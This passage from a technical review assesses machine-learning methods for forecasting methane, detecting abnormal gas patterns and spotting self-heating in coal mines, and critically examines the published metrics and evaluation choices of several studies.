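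Other models use window features, which are numbers that summarise each window. Suppose methane rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.70 percent over ten minutes. The mean is 0.60, the maximum is 0.70 and the slope is 0.02 percentage points per minute. A window in which methane falls steadily from 0.70 to 0.50 has the same mean and maximum, but its slope is negative. The model can also use similar summaries of the airflow and motor currents, and it learns which combinations tend to come before a high reading.

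A random forest learns such combinations with decision trees. One tree might first test whether the maximum methane reading in the window exceeded 0.8 percent, then whether airflow was below 1.5 metres per second, then whether the cutting motors were under heavy load. Each path ends in a group of similar training windows, and the tree's estimate is the share of them that came before a crossing. The forest averages the estimates of hundreds of trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data. Because the tests run in sequence, a tree can learn that weak airflow matters most when the shearer is cutting hard. However, a forest that predicts concentrations averages past values, so its forecast can't exceed the highest concentration in its training data.

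A recurrent neural network takes the readings in order and carries a summary of earlier ones forward. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the most common type in methane forecasting. At each step, it updates a memory c according to

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

where g_t is new information computed from the current readings. The values f_t and i_t lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add. The network learns from the data how to set them. It could, for example, retain the fact that heavy cutting began two minutes ago until the gas arrives at the return end. Nobody has to choose the features by hand, but the network has many more parameters to fit than an autoregressive model, and rare events give it few examples to fit them with.

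### The IJCRS'15 competition

In 2015, a data-mining competition attached to the IJCRS conference gave many teams the same methane forecasting task, using records from the Polish mine. Zagorecki (2015) describes the task and his winning entry in *Application of Sensor Fusion and Data Mining for Prediction of Methane Concentration*. The competition supplied 51,700 records, each containing ten minutes of one-second readings from 28 sensors (16,800 numbers). For three methane sensors near the return end, the teams had to estimate the probability of a warning, defined as a reading of 1.0 percent or more at any time from 181 to 360 seconds after the record ended.

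The 51,700 ten-minute windows must overlap heavily, because end to end they would last about 31 million seconds, more than three times as long as the mine's whole record. Neighbouring windows contain much the same gas movements, so the training data held far fewer than 51,700 independent examples.

The organisers withheld the labels for the test records. During the competition, teams saw scores on only about a fifth of the test data, which limited their ability to tune a model to the final test. The test windows did not overlap, appeared in random order and came from a different period than the training data. Zagorecki considered the change in period the hardest part of the task, because the relation between readings and hazard can change as the face advances, a problem known as concept drift.

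Zagorecki turned each record into 4,914 features. He calculated means, extremes and slopes, fitted curves to whole windows and to each half of them, and measured how closely readings from pairs of sensors moved together. He also created new series from the difference between two methane sensors' readings, which reflects the gas that the air picks up between the two sensors. Features based on maximum and minimum values seemed the most informative.

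For each target sensor, he trained a random forest of 1,000 trees. Neural networks, logistic regression and support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, did consistently worse in his trials. The forests' average AUC over the three sensors was 0.959, the best final score among 50 competitors. A naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent, came second with 0.944. The third-placed team chose logistic regression, using only the last minute of readings from a few sensors.

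These were strong results for 2015, and the test set was better protected than those in most later studies. But the scoring rule makes the task easier than it sounds, because a record counts as a warning if methane is already at 1.1 percent when the record ends and stays there. The model can classify such a record from the current reading alone. The AUC mixes these cases with new crossings, which are the ones a crew wants to be warned about. The rule also counts a record as safe if methane crosses the limit after one minute and drops back before the third.

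Zagorecki reports no alarm cut-off, recall or false alarm rate. He also does not give the AUC from ranking the records by their latest methane reading alone, which would probably have been well above chance. The AUC of 0.959 therefore shows that the forests ranked the records well, but not how much they improved on the readings already displayed in the control room.

In *Predicting Methane Concentration in Longwall Regions Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Tutak and Brodny used a longer horizon of 15 minutes. They gave a neural network readings from the automatic gas-monitoring sensors at a working longwall in Poland's Upper Silesian coalfield, and found satisfactory correlations between its forecasts and the measurements. But if methane changes slowly, a forecast that simply repeats the latest reading will also correlate with later measurements, so correlation alone can't show that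 a network has learned to predict changes.

### Ten algorithms at the ZhongXing mine

*Comparative study of ten machine learning algorithms for short-term forecasting* (Wu, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on readings taken every 15 seconds from one methane sensor at the ZhongXing mine in Shanxi, China. At the mine's request, the researchers used three hours of readings to predict up to one hour ahead. A Charles Darwin University press release, *New study shows AI can forecast mining disasters*, gives the horizon as 30 minutes.

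The main data set ran from 16 April to 16 May 2022. After removing outliers and out-of-range values, the researchers had 28,697 readings, equivalent to only about five days at four readings a minute. They trained on 60 percent of these and tested on the rest. They repeated the comparison on two pairs of days, in December 2021 and June 2022. The table gives the average absolute error on the test data for six of the ten algorithms, presumably in percentage points of methane.

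| Algorithm | April–May 2022 | December 2021 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.0015 | 0.0050 | 0.0022 |
| ARIMA | 0.0015 | 0.0050 | 0.0022 |
| Random forest | 0.0019 | 0.0048 | 0.0027 |
| Support vector machine | 0.0021 | 0.0067 | 0.0046 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.0255 | 0.0098 | 0.0077 |
| LSTM | 0.0296 | 0.0560 | 0.0454 |

For one slowly changing sensor, more elaborate models offered little improvement over linear regression. Linear regression matched ARIMA almost exactly, which is unsurprising because a linear regression on a sensor's own past readings is an autoregressive model. The random forest was slightly better than both in December and slightly worse in the other periods. Linear regression ran in under two seconds on the main data set, while the LSTM took 145 seconds.

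The LSTM's poor showing is harder to interpret because its published errors are inconsistent. The study reports the average absolute error and the sum of all absolute errors, and the sum should equal the average multiplied by the number of test readings, about 11,479. This holds for the first five algorithms in the table, but for the LSTM in April and May, the reported sum implies an average error of 0.133, while the reported average is 0.030.

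Two other neural networks in the study have sums that are too large by a factor of about 11,480, almost exactly the number of test readings. That could happen if the software compared each forecast with every reading instead of only its own. The same mistake would distort the average errors. The study therefore supports linear regression as a strong starting point but is weak evidence that neural networks forecast methane badly.

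The best algorithms had an average error of only 0.0015 percentage points when forecasting up to an hour ahead. That is much less than the smallest step that many mine sensors display, which suggests that the methane concentration at this sensor hardly changed. Results from one sensor in such steady conditions can't support Shafiabady's claim, quoted by Charles Darwin University, that the method "works for all coal mines".

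### Low average errors and missed spikes

The simplest forecast is that methane will stay at its latest reading. This needs no training, so a model is useful only if it does better. Wu and colleagues didn't include this comparison. A model that does better on average may still predict high readings poorly, because they are rare and contribute little to the average.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mine tests three methods on 1,000 five-minute forecasts. Methane barely changes in 990 cases and jumps from 0.5 to 1.2 percent in the other ten. A forecast of "no change" is off by 0.01 percentage points in the quiet cases and by 0.70 at each jump. Model A reduces the error in quiet cases to 0.005 but is also off by 0.70 at every jump. Model B has a larger error of 0.015 in quiet cases but forecasts 1.1 percent before each jump.

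| Method | Average absolute error | Root mean squared error | Jumps forecast above 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No change" | 0.0169 | 0.071 | 0 of 10 |
| Model A | 0.0120 | 0.070 | 0 of 10 |
| Model B | 0.0159 | 0.018 | 10 of 10 |

Model A has the lowest average error, 29 percent below that of the "no change" forecast, but it would never have issued a warning. The root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, shows the difference because it gives large misses more weight. It still doesn't measure how many crossings a model catches. To show that, a study has to report recall and false alarms on new crossings and state the forecast horizon.

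The ZhongXing results include a large error despite a small average error. On the April and May training data, linear regression had an average absolute error of 0.0043 and an average squared error of 0.0186. The largest single error must be at least the second figure divided by the first, or about 4.3. If the unit is percentage points of methane, the model missed at least one reading by more than four points, even though the researchers had removed outliers. The cause may have been a burst of gas, a calibration or a fault.

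The test data contained nothing similar. Given the reported squared error, no single prediction on it could have been off by more than about 0.33 points. The figure of 0.0015 in the table therefore comes from a calm period and can't show how the model would perform when methane rises sharply.

The horizon also affects how hard it is to beat a forecast of "no change". Over 15 seconds, methane usually changes so little that almost any improvement is trivial. Over 30 minutes, the shearer may have crossed much of the face, and the latest reading is a much poorer predictor. An error figure is therefore close to meaningless without its horizon.

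### Graph networks and other forecasters of 2025

Chang and colleagues applied newer neural networks to the Polish records. They forecast methane at one of the three competition sensors, at the upper corner of the face, where gas from the goaf meets gas from the fresh cut. Methane there averaged 0.33 percent over the whole record, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so the 1.0 percent warning level is more than three standard deviations above the average. The raw readings ranged from −2 to 40 percent. Concentrations cannot be negative, so some of these readings must be faults or other artefacts.

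The researchers trained on 80 percent of the data and forecast 12 time steps ahead, using windows of 24 to 168 steps. They tested an LSTM, a gated recurrent unit (a simplified LSTM), a transformer, which weighs all the time steps in a window against one another, and a graph neural network. The graph neural network represents each sensor as a point and learns from the links between points, which suits a mine because air carries gas from one sensor to the next.

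They also used a method called SHAP to find the most useful inputs. It estimates a sensor's contribution by comparing forecasts made with and without that sensor, averaged over many combinations of the others. This left nine inputs, with two neighbouring methane sensors and one of the barometers among the most influential. One of those methane sensors had almost no simple correlation with the target, probably in part because gas takes time to travel between the two locations. SHAP measures how much a model relies on each input, so a sensor can rank highly even if what it measures has no causal effect on the gas.

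With 24-step windows and all the sensors, the graph network's root mean squared error was 0.207, compared with 0.271 to 0.287 for the other three models. Selecting inputs with SHAP lowered it to 0.202, and to 0.200 with 96-step windows. But with the selected inputs and 24-step windows, the transformer had a lower average absolute error than the graph network, 0.100 compared with 0.132. The graph network apparently made fewer large errors and more small ones, as Model B did in the invented example.

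Chang and colleagues do not give the unit of the 0.200 error, so it is unclear how good the result is. If the unit is percentage points of methane, the best network barely improved on predicting the sensor's overall average every time, which would give an error equal to the standard deviation, 0.206. If they rescaled the data to a standard deviation of one, the error is about 0.04 percentage points, a much better result. They also do not state the length of a time step. Twelve steps would be 12 seconds in the original records, or 12 minutes if they averaged the readings by the minute.

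Yuan (2025), in *Mine Gas Time-Series Data Prediction and Fluctuation Monitoring Method*, also applied a graph network to 83,970 records from three gas sensors and an airflow sensor at longwall faces. The method splits each signal into four components that vary at different speeds and filters out noise. The network then learns how the components relate across sensors and time. Over several time steps, its mean absolute error was 0.0087 and its mean squared error was 0.00024 (a root mean squared error of about 0.016). These errors were roughly 9 to 13 percent lower than those of rival graph networks. In the SHAP analysis, the most important gas component contributed 5.8 times as much to the predictions as airflow did.

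Those errors are far smaller than the ones Chang and colleagues report, but the figures aren't comparable because the two studies used different mines and prepared their data differently. Noise filtering also deserves caution in a safety application, because a short spike can look like noise, and removing it makes the remaining signal easier to forecast. *A Method for Predicting Coal-Mine Methane Outburst Volumes and Detecting Anomalies* (2025) likewise decomposes the gas signal before forecasting. A live system can decompose only the readings that have already arrived. If researchers decompose a whole record in advance, information from later readings can leak into the inputs and make the forecasts look better than they are.

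### Estimating methane at the cutting drum

Some of the most dangerous gas is beside the shearer's rotating drum, where picks and falling coal would destroy a fixed sensor. The nearest sensors are further back on the machine or along the face, where air has already diluted the gas.

Demirkan, Duzgun and colleagues tried to fill this gap in *Real-Time Methane Prediction in Underground Longwall Coal Mining Using AI* (2022). They used computational fluid dynamics, which divides a space into small cells and calculates how air and gas move between them. Their simulated face was 300 metres long and 3 metres high, with 150 roof supports and a 10-metre shearer. They divided it into about 31 million cells, between 3 and 30 centimetres in size. Such a simulation can show a pocket of explosive gas beside the drum, but it is far too slow to guide a crew, because the data for each shearer position took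 ten days to produce.

The researchers ran six simulations with the shearer in different positions and recorded 180 seconds of each. They then trained a modified LSTM to reproduce the results. Its inputs for each cell were the coordinates, the distance to the shearer, the air velocity, the methane concentration and the cell's volume. They trained the network on one shearer position and tested it on a simulation with the shearer in a similar place but cutting in the opposite direction. Across six such tests, accuracy ranged from 87.9 to 92.4 percent.

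Training took about 45 days in total on a high-performance computer. The trained network could give a prediction about two minutes after receiving its data. That is much faster than ten days, but the delay still matters at the drum, because a shearer moving at 10 metres per minute would travel 20 metres, twice its own length, before the result appeared.

The reported accuracy covers the whole simulated space. If explosive pockets occupy only a small part of it, a model that labelled every cell safe could score just as well. A crew would need to know what share of the explosive cells the network found and how often it raised a false alarm, but Demirkan and colleagues report neither figure.

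The simulation also gave the network far more data than a mine can measure, including the air velocity and methane concentration in millions of cells. A real longwall has only a handful of sensors, and their readings have delays and errors. The tests don't show whether the network could reconstruct the gas around the drum from so few readings.

Even if the LSTM matched the simulation perfectly, that would show only that it is a fast substitute for the simulation. The researchers acknowledge that its predictions depend on the simulated results and on how closely a real face resembles the modelled one. They cite earlier ventilation surveys as evidence that the simulated flow patterns are realistic, but the general movement of air along a face is easier to verify than a brief pocket of gas beside a drum. In a real seam, the shearer may hit a gassy crack, a roof fall may block part of the airway,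 or a damaged curtain may redirect the air. The training data includes these events only if somebody simulates them. Testing the estimates would require temporary or protected instruments to measure methane close to a working drum, both during ordinary cutting and during the disturbances that a simulation might miss.

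## Detecting abnormal gas patterns without accident examples

Methane exceedances are common enough to train a forecasting model on, but explosions and outbursts are not. An outburst is a sudden ejection of gas and broken coal from the seam, driven by gas pressure and rock stress together. Because there are so few examples of either, researchers often train a model on data from normal production and flag readings that depart from it.

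### Too few accidents to learn from

Cao (2024), in *Analysis of the statistical laws and dynamic effect characteristics*, examined a decade of Chinese outburst accidents and found that 38 of them released an average of 521 tonnes of coal and 35,500 cubic metres of gas. They killed 2.9 times as many people per accident as coal mine accidents in general. But Cao also found that China had almost eliminated the worst outbursts. *Gas Outburst Warning Method in Driving Faces* reports 878 outbursts in Australia between 1895 and 2017, or about seven a year. Many of them happened before mines had electronic monitoring.

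Gas accidents still happen. An outburst at a mine in Lianyuan, Hunan, on 14 August 2026 left seven of the 52 people underground missing, according to Xinhua's *7 missing after coal mine gas outburst in central China's Hunan* (2026). Large explosions are rarer. The Shanxi blast of May 2026 was China's deadliest mine accident in more than a decade, according to Zhang's *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account* (2026). An explosion also needs a source of ignition, which gas sensors don't record, so one build-up of methane can explode while an identical one does not.

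Preventing accidents also reduces the number of accident examples. Cao found that gas spraying from boreholes was the most common precursor of an outburst. If engineers see spraying and drain gas from the seam, and no outburst follows, nobody can tell from the records whether the spraying was a false alarm or the drainage prevented an accident.

Some researchers have trained models on the few accidents available. *Study on coal and gas outburst prediction technology based on multi-model fusion* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used 60 records from one mine in Pingdingshan, China, covering 1984 to 2009. Each record describes the geology, coal, gas and working methods at one site, but includes no continuous sensor readings. Outbursts occurred in 45 of the 60 cases, a far higher share than would occur in any working mine. The researchers trained their models on 50 records and tested them on ten,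 so a single error changes the accuracy by ten percentage points. Only one of the ten test cases was an outburst of more than 100 tonnes.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Coal and gas outburst prediction based on data augmentation and neuroevolution*, created many variants of each record by taking the logarithm of one plus each measured value and multiplying the result by a random number. This enlarged the data set but added no new outbursts. The risk labels are also indirect, because they depend on how many pressure-relief holes the mine had drilled. A site with no precautions got a risk of 0.1, one with 12 to 15 groups of holes got 0.6, and one with 20 groups got 1.0. A model trained on these labels learns to predict the engineers' precautions, which depend on how well the engineers judged the danger.

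### Learning to reproduce normal readings

The usual way to learn normal behaviour is with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. *A Comparative Study of RQA-Guided Attention Mechanisms with LSTM Autoencoder*, which concerns faults in bearings, describes the basic form. An encoder turns a list of readings x into a shorter list z, and a decoder turns z into an estimate x̂ of the original. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ on healthy data. Because z is shorter than x, the network can't just copy the readings and must rely on regularities among them, such as methane rising when the shearer cuts harder.

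The gap between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error, and the system raises an alarm when this error exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, methane in a return airway is usually 0.6 percent during cutting and 0.3 percent when the shearer is idle. A reading of 0.6 percent with the shearer idle is well below any legal limit. But a network trained on data from this face would probably reconstruct it as closer to 0.3 percent, and the large error would flag gas that cutting doesn't explain.

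The method can miss abnormal patterns and raise false alarms. *Unsupervised Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Rotating Machinery Under Submarine-like Environments* warns that an abnormal pattern that resembles normal data may have a low reconstruction error, in which case the system misses it. In *Wind Turbine Fault Detection Through Autoencoder-Based Neural Network and FMSA*, ordinary fluctuations that the training data had not fully covered pushed the error over the limit and caused false alarms. A new ventilation layout could do the same in a mine, because the error measures how unfamiliar the readings are, and unfamiliar readings may be safe.

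Yuan uses change-point detection, rather than reconstruction, to flag abnormal gas. An algorithm divides the record into segments whose readings stay close to the segment's average, with a penalty for each extra cut. It labels a segment a sudden rise if its average exceeds the previous segment's by more than chance would explain. The settings are intended to keep false findings to about one in ten. But each segment must contain at least 58 readings, or 29 minutes of data at one reading every 30 seconds, so the method is better suited to reviewing a shift than to warning a crew.

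### How GasNet represents a longwall

Mao and colleagues designed GasNet, the reconstruction model they tested at the Xinyuan mine, around the layout of the face. Its 16 inputs are eight methane sensors, an airflow sensor, a dust sensor and six readings from the shearer. In the main tests, each input was a series of 100 five-minute averages, covering the last eight hours and 20 minutes. Averaging over five minutes hides short bursts of gas, so this version can only find longer disturbances.

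The researchers based their graph, a network of one-way links between sensors, on the ventilation route and the position of the equipment. The main path runs from an intake sensor to the sensor at the upper corner of the face, then to the face sensor and on to two sensors in the return airway. The shearer's speed and four of its electrical currents all link to one another and to the methane sensor on the shearer, which links to the sensor at the upper corner. The graph has 36 of the 240 possible links between different sensors. The researchers used correlations in the data only to check links that already made physical sense.

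One branch of GasNet, a graph convolutional network, mixes information between linked sensors. Each of its two layers calculates

H′ = σ(ÂHW), with Â = D^(−1/2)(A + I)D^(−1/2)

where H holds a list of numbers describing each sensor and H′ is the updated version. A is a table with a 1 for each link and a 0 everywhere else, and I links each sensor to itself. D counts each sensor's links and keeps well-connected sensors from dominating. W contains the weights that the network learns, and σ is a simple non-linear function. After two layers, a sensor's description can include information from two links away.

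As written, the formula passes information against the direction of the links, from downstream sensors to upstream ones. The software library that Mao and colleagues used normally passes information in the direction of the links, so this may only be a notation error.

The temporal branch, TimesNet, uses a Fourier transform, which breaks a series into waves of different lengths, to find the strongest repeating cycles. It then folds the series into a grid with one cycle per row. If the shearer's work repeats every 100 minutes, for example, the 100 five-minute steps become five rows of 20. The network can compare neighbouring steps along a row and the same stage of successive cycles down a column. A methane peak that comes at the same stage of every cycle is probably routine.

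Cross-attention combines the two branches, weighting the information each receives from the other by its relevance. A final layer uses the result to estimate all 16 inputs.

### GasNet's score and alarm limit

During training, errors on all 16 inputs count equally, so that GasNet learns how methane relates to airflow and cutting. For the alarm, Mao and colleagues used a different formula:

S = average over the window of (mean methane error + 0.1 × mean error of the other inputs)

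Each error is measured in standard deviations of its input. If an unusual cutting pattern gives the shearer, dust and airflow inputs a mean error of 1.5 and the methane sensors a mean error of 0.2, the score is 0.35. An unusual gas pattern with the two errors swapped scores 1.52. With equal weights, both cases would score 1.7, and the unusual cutting would be as likely to cause an alarm as the unusual gas.

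Averaging over the window makes short anomalies harder to detect. An hour of abnormal readings fills only 12 of the 100 steps, so under this formula its errors must be large enough to raise an average taken over more than eight hours.

GasNet raises an alarm when S exceeds the mean of the training scores by more than three standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one normal score in 740 would pass that limit. With a score every five minutes, that would be about one false alarm every two and a half days. Real scores seldom follow a bell curve that closely. The researchers also had no systematic record of abnormal events during the training period, and any such events would have raised the limit.

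### The test at Xinyuan

The test covered 15 April to 13 May 2022. No outburst occurred, so Mao and colleagues relied on abnormal events that mine staff had recorded at the time. These included methane exceedances, jammed drills, gas spraying from boreholes, newly exposed faults and the drilling of extra drainage holes. The researchers labelled the hour before each event as abnormal, giving eight one-hour intervals. The surviving records don't show which type of event followed each interval. Seven of the eight fell between 7 and 11 May, so the test mostly reflects abnormal conditions at one face over a few days.

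GasNet found all eight intervals, for a recall of 1.000. Its precision was 0.881, with 14 false positives, each a five-minute step. These figures use point adjustment, which counts every point in an interval as detected if the model flags any one of them. The table compares GasNet with four of the seven competing models and with altered versions of GasNet.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False positives |
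|---|---|---|---|
| GasNet | 0.881 | 1.000 | 14 |
| Informer | 0.852 | 1.000 | 18 |
| Transformer | 0.748 | 1.000 | 35 |
| FEDformer | 0.819 | 0.875 | 20 |
| DLinear | 0.866 | 0.750 | 12 |
| GasNet with every sensor linked to every other | 0.714 | 0.625 | 26 |
| GasNet's graph branch alone | 0.438 | 0.875 | 117 |
| GasNet's temporal branch alone | 0.619 | 0.375 | 24 |

Informer and FEDformer are transformer variants, and DLinear is a simple linear model. None of them uses a map of the mine. Informer found the same eight intervals as GasNet, with four more false positives. Mao and colleagues trained each model only once, and a different random starting point could easily change a gap that small. They do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

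Replacing the engineering graph with links between every pair of sensors had a much larger effect. Recall fell to 0.625, meaning that GasNet missed three of the eight intervals. This is good evidence that GasNet depends on its graph, but weaker evidence that the task requires one, because Informer and the plain transformer found every interval without it.

Somebody also has to redraw the graph's links if the mine reroutes its air or moves a sensor, and the researchers did not test how much one wrong link would matter. Yuan's forecasting network learns its links from the data, so retraining can update them, but it may connect sensors whose readings varied together by chance.

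### A risk score for methane exceedances

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Event-Driven Multisensor Risk-Evolution Analysis for Methane Early Warning*, tried to detect abnormal conditions before methane exceedances. They used the Polish records from the 2015 competition and the same three target sensors. Their system, which has no neural network, measures how far each of 28 sensor readings is from its usual level, combines the results into one score and gives a warning if the score stays high.

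The first step is robust normalisation, which rescales each reading x as

z = (x − median) / MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of readings from their median. Li and colleagues calculated the median and MAD from an early stretch of the record, so later events could not influence them. A few extreme values hardly affect either figure. For example, if five invented methane readings are 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 2.00 percent, where the last is a calibration peak, the median is 0.40 and the MAD is 0.01. A new reading of 0.50 is then 10 MADs above the median, which gives a z of 10. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, 0.72 and 0.64, the same reading would be slightly below average.

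Next, the researchers chose which direction of change indicates risk for each sensor. High methane, low airflow and weak gas drainage all add to the score, and changes in the opposite direction count as zero. The risk score R is a weighted sum of these values, with equal weights for sensors of the same type.

At least one of the directions looks wrong. The system treats high barometric pressure as a risk and ignores low pressure, although falling pressure draws gas out of the goaf. Li and colleagues say that the directions are a convention for combining the sensors and do not imply cause. Even so, ignoring low pressure discards information that could help predict a rise in methane.

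The system gives a warning when R has been at least 0.30 for at least six of the last 12 seconds, consecutive or not. This filters out an isolated spike of a second or two, but not a longer sensor fault. A single abnormal sensor can be enough to trigger a warning. If all 28 sensors had equal weight, one with a z of 8.4 would raise R to 0.30 by itself.

Li and colleagues extracted 784 exceedances, 705 at the 1.0 percent warning level and 79 at the 1.5 percent alarm level. They merged crossings less than 300 seconds apart. Half of the exceedances at the warning level lasted under three minutes, and the longest lasted more than five hours.

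A warning counted as effective only if it came at least 60 seconds before methane reached 1.0 percent at any of the three target sensors. In the 599 time windows in which a target sensor reached the warning level, the system gave an effective warning in 508 (a rate of 0.848), warned too late in 46 and gave no warning before methane reached that level in 45. The rate is based on these windows, not on all 784 exceedances.

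| Method | Effective warning rate |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' risk score | 0.848 |
| Shewhart control chart | 0.791 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.775 |
| CUSUM control chart | 0.760 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.638 |
| Isolation forest | 0.509 |
| Rate of change | 0.412 |

Control charts have long been used to monitor factories. A Shewhart chart flags values too far from the baseline average, and a CUSUM chart adds up small deviations until the total passes a limit. The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around normal data. The local outlier factor flags readings with few close neighbours, while an isolation forest flags readings that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The Shewhart chart, one of the simplest of these methods, performed best among them but gave effective warnings in about 34 fewer windows than the risk score.

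The comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers did not set the methods to the same false alarm rate. They used a fixed threshold of 0.30 for their own score and a percentile of each method's scores for the others. They also evaluated warnings only around known exceedances, and they acknowledge that the system still needs a test on continuous data that counts false alarms. At the sensor used to compare lead times, the median lead time was 600 seconds, the same length as the period they examined before each event.

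Changing the 0.30 limit made little difference. The effective warning rate was 0.850 with a limit of 0.20 and 0.831 with 0.40. However, the test can't show how many extra false alarms the lower limit would cause.

### What an engineer sees as the reason for a warning

If an alarm reports only "abnormal", an engineer has to search the whole district. The easiest explanation to provide would be a breakdown of the score, which would show the actual calculation behind the alarm. GasNet's score is built from individual sensor errors, so a screen could show that the return airway reads 0.62 percent methane when the expected value was 0.41. Li and colleagues' score is a sum, so an operator could likewise see which sensors contributed most.

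Mao and colleagues offer two other kinds of explanation. One uses the cross-attention weights, which indicate how much each branch of GasNet draws on the other. The share of the graph branch's weight that went to the temporal branch fell from 12.2 percent in normal periods to 9.2 percent in abnormal intervals. The researchers interpret this as greater reliance on patterns that spread across linked sensors. The shift is small, and an engineer can't use it to work out which sensor to check.

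The other explanation comes from a smaller "student" network that the researchers trained to imitate GasNet. They use it to map the sensors and times that contributed most to the student's own output. For a disturbance on 25 April 2022, the map highlighted methane sensors and the airflow sensor, mainly in the last 100 minutes of the window. Those readings would be sensible ones to check first, since field records mention a temporary ventilation disturbance. But 25 April is not among the eight labelled intervals, so the test would have counted an alarm then as false.

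The student network also reproduces GasNet's results poorly. It produced 79 false positives, compared with GasNet's 14, and missed one of the eight intervals. When the two networks disagree about whether there is a problem, the student's map can't explain GasNet's decision. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the maps only as a rough aid for reviewing warnings.

For each exceedance, Li and colleagues draw a chain of sensors leading to the methane sensor. They calculate how closely one sensor's abnormality follows another's after a delay of zero to five seconds, and keep correlations of at least 0.20. Each link's strength is ρe^(−0.2ℓ), where ρ is the correlation and ℓ is the delay in seconds. The strength of a chain is the product of its links' strengths. For example, a chain of two links with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 and delays of one and three seconds has a strength of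 about 0.25, which is weaker than a direct link with a correlation of 0.3 and no delay.

One typical chain begins with the shearer's direction, passes through two motor currents and some environmental readings, and ends at a methane sensor. The delays are too short for this chain to show cutting releasing gas, as it seems to, because air at this face moves less than nine metres in five seconds and gas takes minutes to cross it. The method can't detect a link with a delay of minutes. The motor currents rank highest among the "critical variables", probably because they rise together whenever the shearer starts.

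One barometer appears in 96 percent of the event networks, although barometric pressure barely changes within ten minutes. Two readings that both drift slowly upwards will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The analysis window also continues until three minutes after the exceedance ends, so a link may reflect the mine's response to the gas. Li and colleagues state that their networks show statistical association, not physical cause.

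Neither model can distinguish a cause from something that merely changes at the same time. If dust and methane both rise, harder cutting may have produced both, or a fall in airflow may have let both build up. The correct response is to slow the shearer in the first case and restore the airflow in the second. An engineer could tell which happened by measuring the airflow by hand, or by pausing the shearer with the ventilation unchanged and checking whether the methane falls once the gas already in the air has cleared.

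## Detecting fires and self-heating from carbon monoxide and temperature

Broken coal in the goaf can warm for weeks before it burns, while a seized conveyor roller or a damaged battery can start a fire within minutes. Slow self-heating leaves time to sample the gas and estimate how hot the coal has become. A fast fire needs an alarm that responds within minutes but does not go off every time a diesel vehicle passes.

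### What coal, belts and batteries give off

Gases appear in a rough order as coal warms. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Coal Mine Disaster Risks*, carbon monoxide usually stays below 10 parts per million early on and rises quickly once the coal passes 70 to 90°C. In enclosed areas, oxygen falls below 18 percent and carbon dioxide rises above 1 percent. Ethylene appears above about 110°C, when the coal begins to break down chemically, and ethane often only above 150°C. *Physics-Informed Modified Kolmogorov–Arnold Network for CO Concentration Prediction in Gob Areas* ("gob" means goaf) likewise reports that carbon monoxide typically becomes detectable at 70 to 80°C, before the other marker gases, and then increases almost exponentially.

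These temperatures are only a guide. *Joint Prediction of Goaf Temperature and CO Concentration* (2026) reports changing levels of carbon monoxide and ethane in a goaf in Gansu, China, even though the temperature at the monitoring pipe mostly stayed between 30 and 33°C from January to May 2026. Hotter coal may have been too far from the pipe to affect the temperature reading. Some seams also contain ethane with their methane, so ethane alone doesn't prove that any coal has reached 150°C.

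The hottest spot can move as well. Zhan, Lei and Cheng (2025), in *Nonlinear characteristics and prediction of gas and temperature in coal spontaneous combustion*, heated coal from China's Dafosi mine in a furnace. The coal kept warming even when the oxygen had dropped to between 4 and 5 percent. The hottest point, at first 45 centimetres from the air inlet, moved towards the fresh oxygen until it was 5 centimetres from the inlet, so a thermometer beside the original hot spot would have ended up 40 centimetres from the hottest coal.

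Friction on a conveyor can produce thick smoke but little carbon monoxide. *In-Mine Evaluation of Smoke Detectors* (Morrow and Litton, 1992) reports that the carbon monoxide system at the Cumberland mine in Pennsylvania detected several overheated rollers but missed a few cases in which the belt rubbed against its frame and smoked. A diesel fuel fire on a vehicle, by contrast, produces flames almost at once, so heat, soot and carbon monoxide arrive together.

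An overheating lithium-ion battery gives off flammable gases, including hydrogen and carbon monoxide, sometimes before a flame appears. The danger is thermal runaway, in which reactions inside a cell heat it faster than it can cool and one cell sets off the next. Robinson (2026), in *Virtual modeling reveals safety measures for battery-powered mining systems*, notes that these reactions also produce oxygen, which feeds the fire. An alarm during thermal runaway can start an evacuation or a change in ventilation, but it comes too late to prevent the fire.

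### Graham's ratio

Airflow dilutes carbon monoxide as it does methane, so a low reading can come from hot coal. Graham's ratio largely avoids this problem by dividing the carbon monoxide produced by the oxygen consumed:

Graham's ratio = 100 × CO / (0.265 × N₂ − O₂)

All three gas concentrations are percentages by volume. Fresh air contains 0.265 parts of oxygen for each part of nitrogen (here including argon). Coal doesn't consume nitrogen, so 0.265 × N₂ gives the oxygen the air started with. Subtracting the remaining oxygen gives the oxygen deficiency.

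As an invented example, a goaf sample contains 79.4 percent nitrogen, 20.4 percent oxygen and 0.002 percent carbon monoxide (20 parts per million). The air originally contained 0.265 × 79.4, or 21.04, percent oxygen, so the oxygen deficiency is 0.64 percentage points and the ratio is 100 × 0.002/0.64, or 0.31. If the sample mixes with an equal volume of fresh air, the carbon monoxide falls to 10 parts per million and the deficiency to 0.33 points, but the ratio stays close to 0.3.

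*Oxygen deficiency in Graham's Ratio evaluation* (Bajic, Muller and Gido, 2020) gives levels of Graham's Ratio that mines in Queensland, Australia, often use. A ratio up to 0.2 is normal, and one between 0.2 and 0.4 calls for an investigation. Anything above 0.4 is a trigger that needs checking against the carbon monoxide level.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the coal has consumed little oxygen. Gas analysers typically have a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points. If the oxygen reading for the diluted sample were 0.2 points too high, the oxygen deficiency would appear to be 0.13 points and the ratio would rise to 0.78, even though the coal had not changed. Mines therefore discard ratios based on deficiencies below a minimum, usually 0.3 points.

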